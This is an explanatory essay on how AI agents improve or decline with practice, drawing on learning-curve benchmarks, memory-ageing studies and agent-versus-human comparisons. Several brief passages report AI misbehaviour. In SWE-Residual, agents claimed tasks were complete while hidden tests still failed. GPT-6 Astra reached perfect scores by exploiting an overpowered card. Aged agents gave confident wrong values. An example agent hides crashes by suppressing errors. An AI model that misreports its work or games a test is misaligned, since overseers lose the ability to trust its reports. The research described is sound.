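Individual tasks don't have to follow the smooth curve. In one, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It submitted 224 solutions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. That score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, and almost a third of the rise came between the fourth and fifth hours, when the agent calibrated its model of the two black holes. The derivation allows for jumps like this, as long as they average out over many tasks.

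The derivation also needs several stronger assumptions. There can't be serious bottlenecks, such as one proof step that blocks everything after it. The ceiling has to stay fixed while the agent works. The most demanding assumption is that the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, because an average of S-curves that rise at different times is generally not a log-sigmoid. This is a strong assumption for a collection that ranges from text adventures to machine-checked proofs. If the midpoints are spread out, β partly describes the mix of tasks, and the same agent would have a different β on a different selection. Zhu and colleagues list these conditions and present the derivation as one sufficient mechanism, not as proof that learning must look this way.

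The close fit can't confirm the mechanism either, because one rival curve, the log-probit, had a typical error only 0.008 points larger. That curve would arise if the difficulties of the units followed a log-normal distribution and the agent worked through them with no unit helping another.

### Experience or extra tries

The Weibull curve, another of the rivals, includes the case of an agent that tries at random and never learns. It fitted nearly as well as the rest, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to rule out that the agent improved by luck.

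Zhu and colleagues tested for luck directly on 17 tasks with Opus 4.8. In one condition, the agent worked for 12 hours without a break and kept its files and all its feedback. In the other, it spent its 12 hours on six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased in between, and the researchers kept the best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of six attempts averaged 36.1.

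This comparison applies the stateless twin to a single task. The agent is reset every two hours because there are no separate bugs to reset between. It is good evidence that the long runs did more than collect lucky tries, but the 6.9 points may not come only from learning. A fresh agent loses its half-finished program as well as what it learned about the problem, and some programs may take more than two hours to write. The result also comes from only one model.

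A smaller experiment helps to separate the two. In the Ralph loop, the harness repeatedly starts a new session with an empty context but leaves the files in place. Each session reads and updates a progress file, to which the harness adds the judge's feedback. Sessions were limited to two hours, the same length as the fresh attempts above. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 points with the loop and 42.6 in a normal continuous session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 without it. On average, losing the conversation did no visible harm as long as the files were kept. The results varied considerably between tasks, and a few are based on fewer than three runs, so the loop's small advantage may be chance. The test also doesn't show whether the code or the notes mattered more, since both were kept.

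Zhu and colleagues compared context lengths by running Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context of 200,000 tokens and with one of a million, in the same harness and with the same kind of workspace. Scores with the longer context were 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. So files didn't fully replace context here, at least without the loop's routine of reading and updating notes. If the longer context helped mainly by preserving lessons from many hours earlier, one would expect the gap to widen over time rather than shrink slightly, although both curves flatten towards the end, which could hide some of the effect.

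### Does learning speed double every three months?

*EdgeBench* claims that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. To test this, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts had similar scores, averaging about 6.9 points. They defined learning speed as the points a model gains in two hours, and measured it for models released since September 2025.

The gain rose roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That is about three doublings, so those two models alone imply a doubling time of about 74 days. The three-month figure comes from a line through the top two models at each release date, which depends less on chance variation in any single model's result.

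However, points gained in two hours are not really a speed, because the speedup they imply depends on β. Suppose an old model gains 3.1 points in two hours and a new one gains 25, about eight times as many, and both start near zero and have a ceiling of 50. If β is 1, the log-sigmoid puts their midpoints at 30 hours and 2 hours, so the new model is 15 times as fast. If β is 2, the midpoints are about 7.7 hours and 2 hours, so it is only about four times as fast. The trend in points gained also has to end, because a model that starts near 7 points on a scale of 100 can't gain more than about 93.

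It's also doubtful that the gain measures learning rather than general skill. Similar first attempts are meant to rule out differences in what the models already know. But first attempts that score around 7 out of 100 may be similar only because the tasks are too hard for any model to do well on the first try. A model that writes better code, or writes it faster, would get further in two hours even if it ignored all feedback.

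Zhu and colleagues point out that newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, and that more frequent submissions don't explain the trend. But a more skilled model would probably also waste fewer submissions. The share is also an unreliable measure of progress. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of the five models but finished 12 points behind Opus 4.8.

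The restart experiment would be a better test of whether newer models learn faster. If they do, the difference between a continuous run and the best of several fresh attempts should grow from one generation to the next. Zhu and colleagues report that difference only for Opus 4.8. For now, the trend is best read as a rapid rise in what agents can achieve in two hours on hard problems with good feedback. Better learning is probably part of the rise, but these numbers aren't enough to determine how large a part.

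### Speed as a horizontal gap

A more direct way to compare two agents' speeds is to divide the times they take to reach the same score. On a graph, these are the times at which a horizontal line at that score crosses each curve.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a research note from November 2026, measures speed this way for people working with AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. The runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 runs reached in eight, which is a speedup of 1.8 (8 / 4.4).

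Unlike points gained, this number can be read in hours of work, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the score. If METR had squared every score, the answer would still be 1.8. It does depend on the height at which one draws the line. In the *EdgeBench* averages, Opus 4.8 reached GPT-5.5's four-hour score in a little under three hours, a speedup of about 1.5, and GPT-5.5's twelve-hour score shortly after the sixth hour, a speedup of about 1.9. Over the same period, Opus 4.8's lead in points shrank from 3.6 to 2.9, so someone who looked only at the vertical gap would conclude that GPT-5.5 was catching up.

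Horizontal gaps are also sensitive to noise where the curves are flat. Opus 4.8 gained only 1.7 points between hours 6 and 8, so a one-point error in GPT-5.5's final score would shift the time at which Opus 4.8 reaches that score by more than an hour. If the slower agent's ceiling is lower, the speedup ratio grows without limit as the score being compared approaches that ceiling. A tester should therefore report the speedup at several scores.

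METR's pilot covers one task and compares two models, so the 1.8 isn't a measure of learning. The people in both groups were presumably also getting to know the script as they worked. But the method would work equally well for comparing two identical agents, only one of which has experience of earlier tasks. If the inexperienced agent needs eight hours to reach some level and the experienced one needs three, the experience saved five hours on that task, minus the time the agent spent writing its notes.

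### From one task to a series

In *EdgeBench*, agents learn only within each task, because every run begins with a new workspace and nothing carries over from one of the 134 tasks to the next. The benchmark's t is the number of hours spent on one task, whereas n in Wright's law is the number of tasks finished, and no formula converts β into the exponent of a learning curve across tasks.

The gravitational-wave agent also received an unusual amount of feedback, with scores for 224 versions of the same solution. An agent fixing a company's bugs may get one verdict on each fix, perhaps days later, so it has far less to learn from per hour of work.

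The restart experiment and the warnings about averages and best-so-far scores do carry over. The results also show that an agent can use feedback for twelve hours or more, which it would need to do to learn from a long series.

The two kinds of curve could be measured together. A tester would give an agent a series of related long tasks, let it keep its notes, and fit a separate log-sigmoid to each task. Learning across tasks would then appear as a falling midpoint:

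t_mid(n) = t_mid(1) · n^(−b)

With a first midpoint of 50 minutes and a progress ratio of 80%, the agent would reach half its ceiling on the eighth task in about 26 minutes. Notes might also give the agent a better first attempt without making it improve any faster afterwards. The log-sigmoid can't represent that, because it always starts from zero. The tester would have to add a starting score to the formula and check whether the starting score, the midpoint or the ceiling changes over successive tasks.

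## When experience makes an agent worse

Practice sometimes slows agents down, although the power law and the exponential in the previous section both assume it never does. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examined two methods that let an agent learn from a stream of tasks by keeping written notes. The researchers expected performance to rise by 1.5%, but it fell by 4.5% when they shuffled the order of the tasks.

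"Worse" can mean two things. An agent may do worse than it did earlier in the series but still beat its stateless twin, because it has lost only part of what it gained. Or it may do worse than the twin, in which case erasing its memory would help. At poker, the Sonnet agent that Asawa and colleagues gave a notepad did worse than its twin.

### Copying old mistakes

When an agent retrieves a stored example of a similar task, its answer tends to resemble the stored answer, even if that answer was wrong. If the harness then saves the new answer too, the memory holds two copies of the mistake, and later searches are more likely to find one of them. For example, an agent that once "fixed" a crash by suppressing every error message may do the same for later crashes.

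*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured this with AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's path. The baseline was a version whose memory held the correct path for each past situation instead of the agent's own attempt. An agent that stored every attempt fell further and further behind this baseline, and so did one that filtered its attempts loosely. An agent with a strict filter started behind but gradually improved relative to the baseline and passed it after about 2,000 runs. When the researchers replaced the errors in the two unsuccessful memories with correct paths, the two performed about equally well despite a large difference in size. The errors therefore seem to have caused the poor results, rather than the number of records.

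When an agent copies past mistakes, a tester will see the same error on task after task and a growing gap between the agent and a copy whose memory someone has corrected. Results may also diverge across repeated runs of the same series, since good or bad luck early on affects every later task. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* found that learning from notes can amplify the noise already present in agent tests.

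### Stale notes and near misses

A note can also be right when the agent writes it but become wrong when the environment changes. After such drift, as with the database migration in Continual Learning Bench, the stateful agent's results drop suddenly while its twin's hardly change. A slow decline with no change in the environment must have another cause.

Harm is harder to spot when the agent retrieves a lesson from a similar task that doesn't apply to the current one. For example, it might retrieve its lesson about the invoice exporter while working on a second exporter that has no template. The lesson is accurate, but only for the first exporter. This harm should be concentrated in tasks where the search returned something, so a tester can look for it by splitting the results by what the agent retrieved.

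Splitting tasks by whether the agent retrieved notes can mislead, though. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes Continual-ARC, a test in which small grid puzzles return after a while with new inputs. The agent harness hermes-agent faced 175 returning puzzles. In 46 cases it retrieved something that named the puzzle, and it solved 52% of those using 72.7% of its budget. It solved 81% of the other 129 using 37.8%. The notes may have distracted the agent, or it may have written more notes about puzzles it found hard, which would produce the same numbers even if the notes were harmless.

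A better design sets up misleadingly similar tasks in advance. *Delivered, Not Used* gives an agent 500 bugs in a fixed order and keeps its memory throughout. Where possible, the order places a bug before others that look similar but that experience with it shouldn't help solve. A tester can then compare the agent's results on those later bugs with those of an agent without memory.

### Crowded context and leftovers

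Even accurate and relevant history takes up space in the context, and agents seem to put in less effort as it accumulates. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, relying more on what they had already built and exploring and checking less. On a learning curve that counts only steps, this drop would look like progress. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that agents left to run for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though the harness summarised the conversation whenever it grew too long.

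Extra tools can also make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and specialist agents to a harness in stages and tests whether the main agent can still do the tasks it could do before. In the worst case, backward transfer, the change in results on those earlier tasks, was −34.7%. The model hadn't changed, and in this part of the test it carried no experience forward. A growing skill library could therefore make an agent worse even if every skill in it works.

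If crowding is the cause, performance gets worse as the history grows, whatever the history contains, and recovers when someone clears the context.

Leftover state is any change that earlier work has left on the machine, such as half-finished files, altered settings, or a server still running on the port that the tests need. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 such states from 111 tasks, each left by an agent that had reported its work as complete although hidden tests still failed. The next agent gets the original request and the altered machine, with no hint that anything is wrong. To check whether leftover state is causing a failure, a tester can run a new agent in the old workspace and the old agent, with its notes, in a clean one. If the new agent also fails and the old agent succeeds, the workspace is the cause.

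*ARE-bench* (2026) uses researchers' real workspaces, which still contain outdated versions and failed attempts. Three models passed about 69% of its 75 tasks when the checks covered only the requested output and general good practice. They passed 28.4% to 40.0% when the checks also covered earlier decisions and the state of the workspace. Adding checks can only lower a pass rate, but a drop this large suggests that the models often ignored what was already there.

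Changes left over from earlier tasks can also make an agent look more capable than it is. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents on phones that it doesn't fully reset between tasks, but it wipes the phones periodically because the accumulated changes could otherwise make a fixed set of tasks trivial. *SlopCodeBench* showed that an agent's code can also get worse as the agent builds on it. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where every step builds on the agent's own earlier code, the best model's solve rate was only 18.5%.

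### How agents age

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) call an agent's gradual loss of reliability after deployment "aging". Their benchmark, AgingBench, gives an agent a long series of invented work sessions containing facts such as budgets and project decisions, and tests it on those facts at intervals. It covers six settings, ten memory systems and six models, with 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. In the main experiments, the agent works through 50 sessions totalling about 122,000 tokens and answers questions at ten checkpoints, starting at the eighth session. A program checks each answer against a key.

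The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of ageing. In compression ageing, facts disappear as the system summarises or rewrites its memory. In interference ageing, a fact is still in memory, but similar facts make it harder to retrieve. In revision ageing, the agent gives an old value after the value has changed. Maintenance ageing results from something done to the agent, such as having a new model manage its memory. The table shows the losses by session 50 with GPT-6 Luna.

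| Memory system | Facts gone from memory (%) | Accuracy lost on facts still in memory (points) | Changed facts answered with an old value (%) | Extra facts lost after a change of model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversation | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
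| Running summary | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Consolidating memory | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often return outdated ones. The consolidating memory, which keeps rewriting itself, tracks changes well but loses nearly every fact that stays the same.

A newer model doesn't always help. The consolidating memory lost 30% of its facts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 88% with Haiku 5.5. When the researchers switched from the older model to the newer one at session 30, the share of facts left in memory ended up 64 percentage points lower than in a matched run without the switch. Written notes carry over to a new model, as described in the section on memory, but the new model may lose facts when it edits them.

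Much of this decline doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. When the agent searched the raw conversation, its accuracy fell as similar facts accumulated, yet it rarely declined to answer. Instead, it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, in a well-formed reply. Zhu, Ro and colleagues caution that they told the agent to reply with only a value, which discourages it from admitting that it doesn't know. But they saw something similar when they gave the agent tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my gym". Accuracy was lower than with direct questions, and most of the failed drafts still looked complete. Only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail.

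A test that checks whether an agent follows instructions and finishes its work could therefore give the same result in month six as on day one, even as the agent's figures became increasingly wrong. To catch this, a tester has to plant exact values, such as a timeout or a version number, early in the series and regularly set tasks that need them.

The study measures ageing in the milder sense, because even a badly aged agent knows more of the planted facts than a stateless twin, which would know none. The results also concern facts from conversations, and an agent's skill at fixing bugs in a familiar codebase may last longer than its memory for a particular number.

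### Tracing a wrong answer

When an agent forgets the lesson about the template, it may never have saved the lesson, the search may have missed it, or the model may have read it and ignored it. AgingBench distinguishes these by asking the same questions under three conditions. In the normal condition, the agent's accuracy is A₁. Next, a perfect search replaces the agent's own and returns every item in its memory that contains the right value or a competing one, which gives A₂. Last, the agent sees the original passages from the history, which gives A₃. Then

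search error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

If an agent scored 55%, 75% and 95%, 20 of its 45 points of error would come from searching, 20 from writing and 5 from using the information in front of it. A stronger model would probably recover few of the 20 search points if a separate index does the searching. This matches the results for search over the raw conversation, where the share of outdated answers fell only from 57% with GPT-4o-mini to 54% with GPT-6 Luna. With notes that the model manages itself, the share fell from 50% to 6%.

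Every system failed on some questions, such as how many times a setting has changed. Answering this requires the whole series of updates, and accuracy fell as the number of changes grew, even when the full history was in context. The paper suggests keeping a running total that is updated each time a change is recorded.

The three stages can interact, so Zhu, Ro and colleagues treat the split as a guide to where repairs should start. The split would also be harder to use on a real codebase, because someone must know which past passage contains the answer.

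### Sessions that never reset

In *No Reset* (2026), Romain Froger and colleagues tested whether agents that do well on separate tasks stay reliable when nothing is erased between tasks. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that Froger's team built sequential versions of two standard benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, in which the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carried over from one task to the next. Agents that scored well on the ordinary versions became noticeably less reliable as this material accumulated.

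The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train agents on whole sequences of tasks instead of single tasks. This made the agents more reliable in continuous sessions, including on kinds of tasks they hadn't trained on. Voss gives no figures for the fall or the recovery, so the article supports the direction of both effects but not their size.

*HandsOffBench* (2026) made a similar comparison using everyday projects spread over many web applications. Under identical scoring, its agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a complete project than on the same subtasks in isolation. The best system completed 38.5% of subtasks, and no system completed a project. But later stages depend on earlier results, so part of the difference comes from errors in those results rather than from too much history.

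The available figures on the effect of training come from robots. *CRONOS* (2026) trained robot-control models with either frequent or much rarer resets of the scene, then had them do four tasks in a row. Both kinds of training gave similar results on the first task, so a test of single tasks would have found almost no difference. On the second task, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training with rare resets and 26% with frequent ones. By the fourth, the rare-reset version had nearly twice the success rate. Whether language-model agents would benefit as much is unknown, but the result makes it plausible that some of their decline comes from never having practised in a messy environment.

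### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to store less. The strict filter in the driving study is one example, and Continual-ARC is another. When the agents in Continual-ARC decided what to keep, they saved at most 1.7 points of their budget on returning puzzles. The skills that hermes-agent stored held general advice, and another harness, prime-agent, never created its store of notes. When the researchers told the agents to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the part of the budget that learning could save.

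The ageing results suggest retiring a note when something replaces it, rather than at a set age. Deleting notes by age would remove a test command that has worked for two years along with advice about a generator that the team removed last week. MemoryOS kept old versions and answered with them 85% of the time, while the consolidating memory deleted them and lost almost everything else. An archive outside the normal search would keep old versions for questions about what changed.

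Stored procedures need re-testing whenever the model, the harness or the codebase changes. The evidence for this is indirect, because *EvoHarnessBench* and AgingBench show that such changes can cause large losses but don't measure how much regular checks would recover. The most worth spending on a check is easy to calculate. For example, if a script has a 5% chance of being broken and a broken one wastes $4, testing it before use is worth up to 20 cents.

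The last resort is a fresh start. *LongDS-Bench* reset the environment once partway through each task, which helped where the uninterrupted run was doing badly and hurt where it was doing well. Chance explains some of this pattern, because the paper sorted the tasks by the uninterrupted run's accuracy on the same requests it used for the comparison. A run that was merely unlucky would be counted as doing badly, and almost any second attempt would look better. *Is this machine playing?* took a gentler approach and restarted the session every hour. Five minutes before each restart, a message told the agent to update its memory files. The paper reports that this helped with the idling but doesn't measure how much.

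It takes many tasks to notice that an agent has fallen below its stateless twin. If the twin fixes 50% of its bugs and the agent fixes 40%, each would need about 200 bugs before the difference reached two standard deviations. Planted facts and step counts often give an earlier warning. After a warning, it makes sense to clear the context first, then the notes, then the workspace, stopping when performance recovers. This discards as little as possible and shows where the problem was.

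### The curve when learning and decay act together

What an agent can learn about one codebase is limited, while the clutter may keep growing. A simple way to combine the two is to add a steady cost to the exponential curve from the previous section:

T(n) = F + (T(1) − F) · e^(−c(n−1)) + d(n−1)

Here d is the time each earlier bug adds to the current one, through extra reading, wrong turns and leftover files. With the same values as before (a first bug of 60 minutes, a floor F of 25 minutes and c = 0.26) and d = 0.25 minutes, the time per bug falls to about 29 minutes by the fifteenth bug and then rises. The fiftieth bug takes 37 minutes, and the 141st takes as long as the first.

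This curve stays within about five minutes of an 80% power law for the first sixteen bugs. For the sixty-fourth bug, the power law predicts 16 minutes and this curve predicts 41. A short series can therefore look like healthy learning even if performance later declines.

If a wiped agent can learn everything again at the same rate, the best time to wipe the stateful agent is well before it falls below its twin. Using the same numbers, wiping it about every 35 bugs gives the lowest average time, about 34 minutes per bug, while waiting until it falls below its twin at the 141st bug gives about 44. Drift adds a sudden jump each time the environment changes, followed by another period of learning, so a long deployment may have a sawtooth curve.

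The value of d is invented, and for some agents it may be close to zero over the lengths researchers have tested. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, all five agents converged faster on average with their experience than without it, and several had a larger advantage on later tasks than on earlier ones. The effect on the quality of their final solutions varied much more, both between agents and between types of task. Agents that save selectively may also start more slowly and peak later, like the driving agent that needed 2,000 runs to overtake its baseline.

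## Comparing agents' gains from practice with people's

An agent that retains information between attempts can outperform an otherwise identical agent that doesn't, and still learn far more slowly than a person would from the same work. To compare agents with people, a tester has to give both the same task, the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

Equally good learners can look very different if they do different kinds of work, repeat it a different number of times, or get feedback at different speeds. Human workers have different progress ratios in machining and assembly, so comparing an agent's curve for one kind of work with a person's for another would reveal little about how well either learns. A person who has done sixty-four jobs would seem a better learner than an agent that has done four, even if their curves were identical. And an agent that gets a test result within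 seconds has more chances to correct itself than an engineer who waits days for a code review.

Starting level is harder to deal with, because testers can't make an agent and a person start equal. Suppose a test has a maximum of 21 points, and a person goes from 4 to 12 while an agent goes from 12 to 17. The agent finishes higher and has the larger normalised gain, 56% to 47%, but the person has the larger raw gain, 8 points to 5.

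### Ten playthroughs of a board game

The research group Epoch AI built a test of this kind around Earthborne Rangers, a game in which a player assembles a deck of cards and uses it to explore a wilderness and complete missions. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* says the group chose the game because it is obscure, so models probably haven't memorised it, and because nearly all of it is text, so poor vision shouldn't hold them back. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Players have to discover what the 21 objectives are.

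The first eight playthroughs are practice. The score is the better of the last two, and the players know this from the start.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Playthroughs | 10 | Up to 10 |
| What carries over | Written notes and automatic summaries | Memory |
| Measure of starting level | A separate run of two playthroughs, both scored | Their own first two playthroughs, unscored |
| Sample | 5 runs per model (10 for older models) | 13 people |
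| One overpowered card | Banned since September 2026 | Allowed |

For most models, the harness compacts the conversation whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens. This happens several times per playthrough, so an agent can't keep even one full game in context. To remember exactly how a card works, it has to write that down in its notes directory. Anthropic's Fable models get a longer context because they play noticeably better with one.

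An agent's learning score is its result after eight practice games minus its result in a separate run with no practice. In the run with no practice, which is close to the stateless twin of earlier sections, Epoch AI tells the agent to score as high as it can immediately. People can't have their memories erased, so Epoch AI subtracts each person's better score in the first two games from their better score in the last two.

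Epoch AI ran the human tests in July and August 2026 with 15 people from the benchmark creators' networks. Two of the 15 dropped out. Epoch AI paid participants $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives and 50% for reaching 15. Participants used the same game engine as the agents, through a text interface with a few conveniences such as colour-coded keywords.

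The measured human gains could be too high or too low. People knew that their early games didn't count, so they might have played carelessly at first and seemed to improve more than they did. However, Epoch AI reviewed the records and saw earnest attempts from the beginning. Some participants already knew the game, which left them less to learn. Participants could also end practice early by naming their next two games as the scored ones, so not everyone had eight games of practice.

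Taking the better of two games also complicates the comparison because it favors more erratic play. If practice raised the standard deviation of a player's scores from one objective to four without changing the mean, the better of two scores would still rise by about 1.7 objectives on average.

### From flat scores to nearly human gains

In the first results, from July, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement at a board game even over 30 playthroughs (Epoch AI, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). Two of them outscored models from a year earlier, but they were already ahead in the first games, so final scores alone would show progress that did not come from practice.

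The agents failed to learn a quite basic skill, which is to limit "fatigue". Enemies and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and so plays about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and played 7.7 rounds, not much better than the 5.3 rounds of random play. The agents also experimented little with decks. The best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst, but Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as two older models did.

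Bad notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the agents a guide written by an experienced player, they reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so the agents could follow advice that was explicit enough, but they weren't writing such advice for themselves. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark that month, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability it wants to measure. The same models might therefore make larger gains with a more helpful harness.

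By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 was reaching five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models were gaining two or three. For comparison, changing when the harness compacts the conversation had shifted some earlier models' scores by one to three objectives.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three new models, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, with gains almost as large as people's. Opus 5.5 isn't among the three, perhaps because its gain of five objectives came from a single setting.

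OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts at the game by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the research summaries in Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's strategy, so Epoch AI banned it. The best human player had also used it when scoring 21 out of 21, the top human score. The final scores of people and current models are therefore not quite comparable, and the ban probably makes the models look worse beside the best person.

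The "almost as much" comparison also depends on the average gain of 13 people. If their gains had a standard deviation of four objectives, the standard error of that average would be 1.1 objectives, about as large as many of the differences between models. The change since July is much clearer than the exact size of the remaining gap.

### What a board game can show about engineering

Epoch AI treats the game Earthborne Rangers as a stand-in for learning on the job, because figuring something out from scratch is similar in both. The two are alike in one respect. An agent that improves at the game has kept useful notes over play that would take a person dozens of hours and acted on them later, and an agent working through fifty bugs needs to do the same.

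But the game suits note-taking much better than a codebase does. Every playthrough starts from the same segment of the campaign, and a card that was strong in the first game is just as strong in the tenth. In a codebase, the generator that an agent made a note about may be gone by next week. A lucky discovery can also be worth far more in a game, as with GPT-6 Astra's card. And because models see enormous amounts of code in training, an agent may start work on a codebase already knowing most of what practice would have taught it, as seems to have happened with GitLab in the test of business platforms.

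A model that learns games well can still fall short at a job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from Epoch's work. EBR-bench is good evidence that some models can now improve by using their own notes, but it can't be used to estimate a progress ratio for fixing bugs.

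### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

Another way to compare agents with people is to measure how much experience each needs to understand something new. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small turn-based games made for this purpose. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and is not told the rules or the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so each game resembles a very short series of related tasks.

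The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median number among people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them.

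Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. This is what the foundation means when it says people can solve all of the games. The baseline leaves out anyone who got stuck on a level, so it is a slightly harder target than the typical person's performance would be.

At ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Some later models could pass a level without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports, among other failures, that a model that had beaten a level couldn't use that success to work out which actions had been right.

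GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark a few months later. Its score depended heavily on what the harness carried from one turn to the next, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows:

| Reasoning effort | Notes the model chose to keep (%) | Hidden reasoning kept, long conversations compacted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
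| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With its earlier reasoning preserved, the model did better at low effort than at maximum effort with notes alone. Its notes evidently omitted something it had worked out. At maximum effort with the reasoning preserved, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with a harness of the same type. The winner of the separate competition for open-source systems that run offline scored 72.56%.

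Agents can now learn the rules of such games in fewer moves than ordinary people need, but the computing costs more than paying a person to play. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while a human tester received about $13 per attempt and $5 more for finishing.

The result is weaker evidence about practice over a long series, because nothing carries over between games and the rise from 0.50% to 99.9% came from new models, each with fixed weights. Some of the rise may also reflect earlier training. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games, in which case part of the learning would happen before the test. The private games differ from the public ones by design, which limits this advantage but can't rule it out.

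### The maintainer's head start

In engineering, the nearest thing to a measurement of people's gains from practice compares people who know a codebase with people who don't. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, reports this comparison for a small set of pull requests (proposed code changes) from METR's internal work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the issues.

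The paper attributes such differences to "context", meaning knowledge that experienced employees have but that most outside experts lack and the task description doesn't include. For example, a maintainer who has seen similar bugs can guess the cause of a new one, knows where to look, and knows whether the organisation prefers a quick patch or a thorough repair.

Repetition alone can hardly explain the whole multiple. On an 80% curve, becoming 5 times as fast takes about seven doublings, or roughly 150 issues, which a maintainer might well have handled. Becoming 18 times as fast takes about thirteen doublings, or 8,000 issues. On a steeper 70% curve, the figures are about 23 and 275 issues. So either familiarity with a codebase speeds up work much sooner than the standard curve implies, or the gap also has other causes. For instance, maintainers may have written the faulty code themselves,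 and the two groups may have differed in skill.

The comparison also has no measurements between the newcomer and the expert. Timing the same contractors on their second, tenth and fiftieth issues would show how quickly they closed the gap. Until someone does that, the factor of 5 to 18, which comes from very few tasks, is best treated as a rough indication of how much faster an insider can be.

Measured gains for agents are much smaller. Keeping a directory made the ServiceNow agent about 1.8 times as cost-efficient as a stateless version, and the Lean library made the proving agent at most about 2.6 times as fast. Neither agent was fixing bugs, and an agent that can read a repository in minutes is less disadvantaged as a newcomer. Even so, if notes can capture what maintainers know, agents have probably captured only a little of it so far.

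Agents without that knowledge seem to perform like newcomers. Kwa and colleagues found that the agents' success on the internal pull requests was consistent with their measured time horizons when task length was measured by the contractors' times. By that measure, a "two-hour" task could take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

### Copied lessons and long careers

A person's practice mostly benefits that person. Engineers write documentation and teach one another, but each new colleague still has to build fluency. An agent's notes are files, so a company can give them to every other instance at once.

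If the first bug takes an hour to fix and times follow an 80% learning curve, the first sixteen bugs take about nine hours. Fifty new engineers who each worked through sixteen bugs would spend about 446 hours in total. If one agent spent the nine hours and its notes held everything it had learned, forty-nine other agents with those notes could each fix their first bug in 24 minutes, the time the curve gives for the seventeenth. A forecaster who assumed that each agent had to train separately, as people do, would therefore overstate the total time spent learning.

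Instances can also exchange lessons while they work. Four Gemini 4 Argon agents beat Minecraft's final boss, the Ender Dragon, without human help by sharing tips, threats and mistakes, as Dent (2026) reports in *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. Epoch AI has added a version of EBR-bench in which a lead agent can have up to four subagents playing at once, partly because single agents kept trying the same strategies.

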